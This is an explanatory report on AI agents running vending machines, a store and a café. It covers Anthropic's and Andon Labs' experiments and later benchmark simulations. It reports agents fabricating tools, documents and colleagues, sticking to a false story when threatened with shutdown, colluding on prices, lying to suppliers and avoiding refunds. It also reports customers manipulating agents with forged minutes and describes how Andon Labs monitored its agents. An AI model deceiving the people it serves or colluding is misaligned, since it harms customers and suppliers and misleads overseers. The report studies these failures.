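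People had to cancel some of the agents' bad deals, so the agents did not manage the shop alone, and its profits partly reflect that help. Their reliance on people for physical work and purchase approvals is weaker evidence against their ability to run a business, since any vending machine needs someone to fill it and many companies require human managers to get a second signature. Neither company reported how often people stepped in or how long it took, so outsiders can't estimate what the shop would have earned without that help.

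Anthropic concluded that agents are "on the cusp" of roles such as running a business by themselves. That seems fair for the routine work, because by late 2025 Claudius could reliably find an item, price it above cost and complete the sale. But the agents never worked for long without people there to catch their errors, so the experiment can't show how close they were to running the shop alone. Anthropic's other conclusion, that a wide gap separates "capable" from "completely robust," has better support. A setup much like the one that made steady profits in Anthropic's offices gave away its stock in a newsroom. Human shopkeepers get conned too, but few would agree to sell a Cybertruck for $1, as one agent did.

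### Was it helpfulness?

Anthropic suspects that many of the problems came from training the models to be helpful. It thinks they made business decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice" when the job called for a hard-nosed trader. Andon Labs similarly described all its agents as very sycophantic, meaning they tended to please whoever they were talking to at the expense of their task.

This explanation works best where an agent knew what a deal would cost and agreed anyway, as with the discounts agents gave after being told not to and the many favors Seymour Cash approved. It works less well where customers lied. Even a trader who cared only about profit would have obeyed the Journal's forged board minutes after believing them, so something else has to explain why the agents believed them.

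The agents gave in partly because they lacked information. Claudius couldn't see who took items from the fridge or ask a whole department how it had voted. Andon Labs found that when its agents gave customers false information about their orders, the correct information had sometimes dropped out of the context window, or the agent had failed to check with a tool. Weak identity checks made this worse, as with the $5 MacBooks. But better checks on Slack accounts would not have stopped Katherine Long, the Journal reporter with the forged minutes, because she didn't need to impersonate anyone on Slack.

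Some mistakes look like bad judgment rather than a wish to be nice. Claudius offered its would-be security guard less than the minimum wage, and it planned to message unidentified thieves. Andon Labs also listed poor judgment alongside its agents' eagerness to please.

The customers were also unusual, because many worked at AI companies and enjoyed making models fail. Andon Labs conceded that relying on them sacrificed some realism. An ordinary office shop would probably see far fewer attacks, but a business open to the public would attract people who wanted money more than a funny story, and they might be more persistent.

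The agents were probably willing to say yes largely because they were helpful, but they accepted such weak reasons because of poor checks and poor judgment. Nobody ran the same shop with a model trained to be less accommodating, which would be the most direct way to tell these causes apart.

### Inventions by OpenAI's models

Andon Labs' other machines offer some evidence on whether the problem was specific to Claude. When Axel Backlund asked an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 how it was interacting with Amazon, it described a script that logged into the company's account, filled the cart and stopped at the final button for a person to click. It had no such script. When Backlund said so, the agent replied that the script ran on a backend server, so it didn't appear in its list of tools. Asked for details, it gave a name, "amz_cart_stager," and a list of inputs. Backlund then threatened to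 replace the model or shut the system down. The agent promised to stop preparing carts but never admitted that it hadn't prepared any.

Another agent ran on gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model that anyone can download. Lukas Petersson asked who on its team made sure prices were fair, and it described a pricing and finance team with four roles. When Petersson asked for names, the model wrote in its reasoning that it should not fabricate real names, then made up four people and presented them as colleagues. The same model later invented a safety inspection report for the vending machine, with findings and a link. It said it had emailed a copy, although it had written in its reasoning that it had no document and couldn't send email.

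Andon Labs saw a pattern of agents fabricating things to please customers. The inspection report fits this pattern, since Petersson kept asking for it. GPT-5's behavior fits less well, because sticking to a false story under threat of shutdown was unlikely to please Backlund. The model may have been defending its earlier answer. Claude wasn't the only model that gave a satisfying answer instead of a true one, but Andon Labs didn't report how often each model did this, so we can't tell from these cases whether Claude was better or worse than the others.

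### Newer models in a simulated year

If training caused the trouble, different training might fix it. Andon Labs' 2026 simulations are relevant here, although their setting differs a lot from an office shop. Vending-Bench 2 again starts each model with $500, and the model is told that it will be "judged solely" on its final bank balance. Some suppliers try to cheat the model, and unhappy customers email to demand refunds. A competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, puts several models' machines at the same location and lets the models email each other.

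The table gives average balances from the solo version, with conduct from both versions.

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct that Andon Labs reported |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Formed price cartels and lied about paying refunds |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Outside the top ten (below $7,343) | Fixed prices less often; no deception found |
| Claude Fable 5 | Outside the top ten (below $7,343) | Lied to a supplier and started price cartels |
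| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented rival quotes, joined cartels and avoided refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected cartels, but lied to suppliers and refused refunds |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |

The leaderboard lists its figures as five-run averages, but Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), posted in September, gives the same figures for Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra as six-run averages.

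Opus 4.6, released in February, was a large improvement. Futurism reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had averaged just under $5,500. Opus 4.8 then did worse. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run. It also accepted supplier prices about twice as high.

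*AI Will Make a Perfect CEO One Day* (Novak, 2026) attributes Opus 4.8's drop to Anthropic's removal of training "focused on business skills and robustness against adversarial agents," which Andon Labs thought had also contributed to dishonest dealing. But Opus 4.8 did much better when Andon Labs set it to reason less, though still worse than Opus 4.7. At the highest setting, it wrote about five times as much reasoning, which filled its context window, so the software had to condense its history more than twice as often. Opus 4.8 may therefore have seemed gullible partly because it had forgotten earlier information.

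Deception returned in June with Fable 5, which falsely told a supplier that a competitor was quoting less. It was also the only model to propose price fixing in five arena runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that in other simulations it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, against 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. These are small samples. A gap at least that large would appear about one time in ten even if both models were equally likely to collude.

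Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its arena games. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that it broke 11 truces with rivals and paid only $8.54 in refunds in those games. GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 in refunds and still won. The article also wrongly presents Opus 5's solo score of $11,182 as a result of this competition. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and always rejected it. However, it once took the prices it had paid one supplier, reduced them by about 21%, and told a new supplier that these were what it had paid.

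GPT-6 Astra earned the most without lying, so misconduct was not necessary for high earnings. Fable 5 lied and colluded but finished behind both of its arena opponents.

The simulations and the office shop put agents in different situations, so these results don't show that agents that once gave in too easily have become dishonest. Claudius served employees who chatted with it and asked for favors, while the simulated agents faced suppliers and AI rivals and had a single number to maximize. The models also often recognized that they were in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway." A model that ignores refund emails from simulated customers might still give a PlayStation to a persuasive journalist. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the office shop used, had rejected collusion in Andon Labs' simulations because "ethics and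 integrity matter more than short-term gains."

Still, the tests weaken the idea that models will always be too nice. They also suggest that resisting scams and treating others honestly are separate qualities. According to Novak, scammers couldn't trick Opus 5 out of money, yet it deceived its suppliers. Opus 4.8 was more honest but lost money to fraud.

### Running machines with nobody to please

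*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, October 2026) is a simulation without customer conversations. It put each model in charge of 20 vending machines for 180 days, with 40,000 yuan and a shared warehouse. Deliveries took three days, and each visit to restock a machine cost 35 yuan. The researchers based demand on sales records from 99 real machines but chose the price sensitivities themselves.

They compared the models with a program that follows fixed rules. It estimates demand from the past 30 days, weighs the cost of running out against the cost of holding or wasting stock, and restocks weekly. The program finished with about 211,000 yuan in cash and stock. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol averaged about 309,000 over three runs, but the other four models did worse than the program, ranging from GLM-5.3-Flash at about 148,000 down to Kimi K3 at about 92,000. Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged about 103,000.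 It wasted very little stock, but its typical machine was empty on a quarter of days.

All 15 runs made money, so the models could run the business at a basic level. Simple rules would often have prevented their errors. In one run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash paid for a visit to add just four items to a machine that had earned about 5 yuan since the previous day. GLM-5.3-Flash tried to hand out more stock than it had, corrected itself, and made the same mistake five days later. Eagerness to please customers can't explain these errors, which supports treating poor planning and judgment as a separate weakness. The comparison used only one simulated world, and two of the four losing models were "Flash" versions, which developers usually build for speed and low cost.

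### A store, a café and fifteen websites

Andon Labs also moved on to larger real businesses. In April 2026 it opened Andon Market in San Francisco's Cow Hollow neighborhood, with human employees and an AI manager called Luna, which runs on Claude models. *World's first AI store manager*, a September episode of Kim Komando's show, reports that Luna had a budget of $100,000, signed the lease, negotiated with suppliers and hired staff. A language model can't be a party to a lease, so the company is presumably the one bound by it.

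Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that an employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but that Luna, the AI manager, had forgotten the policy it wrote and acted only after someone reminded it. The delay was at least partly a memory failure, though from the outside it would have looked like kindness. The August headlines saying that Luna had fired the worker also overstated its role. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that Luna gave repeated warnings and recommended dismissal, and that people reviewed the decision and carried it out. The office shop had divided its purchasing in the same way.

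Andon Market does not seem to be doing well. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) summarized an SFGate reporter's account of visiting, under a headline about the store having no customers, offering nothing useful and losing money fast. One visit is weak evidence of how much a store sells, but nothing suggests that Andon Market has made a profit.

Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee*, writes that the store has no clear purpose "beyond as a marketing tool" for Andon Labs, and admits that covering it helps the company. The criticism has some force, because a company that gains from attention has a reason to promote its most entertaining episodes. But losses and forgotten policies are still informative, as long as outsiders can see the dull weeks too.

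There is less public information about Andon Labs' café in Stockholm. Distill Intelligence's *andon labs*, a brief summary of the company's work, credits the café's agent, Mona, with 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales, a few thousand dollars. Mona also accepted a loss on one event in exchange for exposure. The sales figure alone doesn't show whether the café covers its rent and wages.

In Andon Labs' newest test, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models start without ready-made premises, think up their own businesses and try to sell to the public. In early December 2026 the project listed 15 businesses, including a same-day printer of funeral programs. Together they had made 12 sales and lost about $2,700, and none was in profit. These results are early, and new businesses often lose money at first. The office shop started with much more, since Anthropic had provided the space and hundreds of curious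 customers worked nearby.

### Guardrails that don't get in the way

Anthropic ended its report by saying that the industry's challenge is to create guardrails general enough to cover behavior nobody predicted, but not so restrictive that they limit what the models can earn. It did not propose a particular design.

A ban on selling below cost, enforced by the checkout software, would stop customers from talking the agent into giving away a PlayStation. But it would also stop the shop from clearing out stale snacks at a discount, and it would not have affected the onion contract or the security job, which never went through the checkout.

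A broader rule could require a verified person to confirm before an agent changes its own instructions, hires anyone or signs an unusual contract. That would have covered the forged minutes, Mihir's election and the onion contract. These decisions are rare in a snack shop, so the rule would barely slow ordinary sales. Someone presumably approved the PlayStation, so the reviewer would also need to take the job seriously.

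None of this addresses an agent that lies to suppliers while its profits rise. TechRepublic recommends explicit bans on false claims and price coordination, plus human review of actions above a set level of risk or value. The bans are worth writing down, but someone also has to check what the agents do, because Andon Labs' agents gave discounts despite clear instructions, and Fable 5 called price fixing unethical and illegal before proposing it.

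Andon Labs was already trying to monitor its agents with separate language models in 2025. These models read the agents' messages in short, overlapping stretches and reported obvious misbehavior as it happened. From time to time, a reasoning model searched longer records for problems that had built up slowly. This kind of monitoring is general and doesn't restrict the agents, but a short stretch of messages often isn't enough to determine whether a statement is true. A monitor could have caught GPT-5's imaginary script only if it also had the agent's real list of tools. To catch what the monitors missed, Andon Labs' staff read almost every customer conversation themselves, which was practical because the company had only seven machines.
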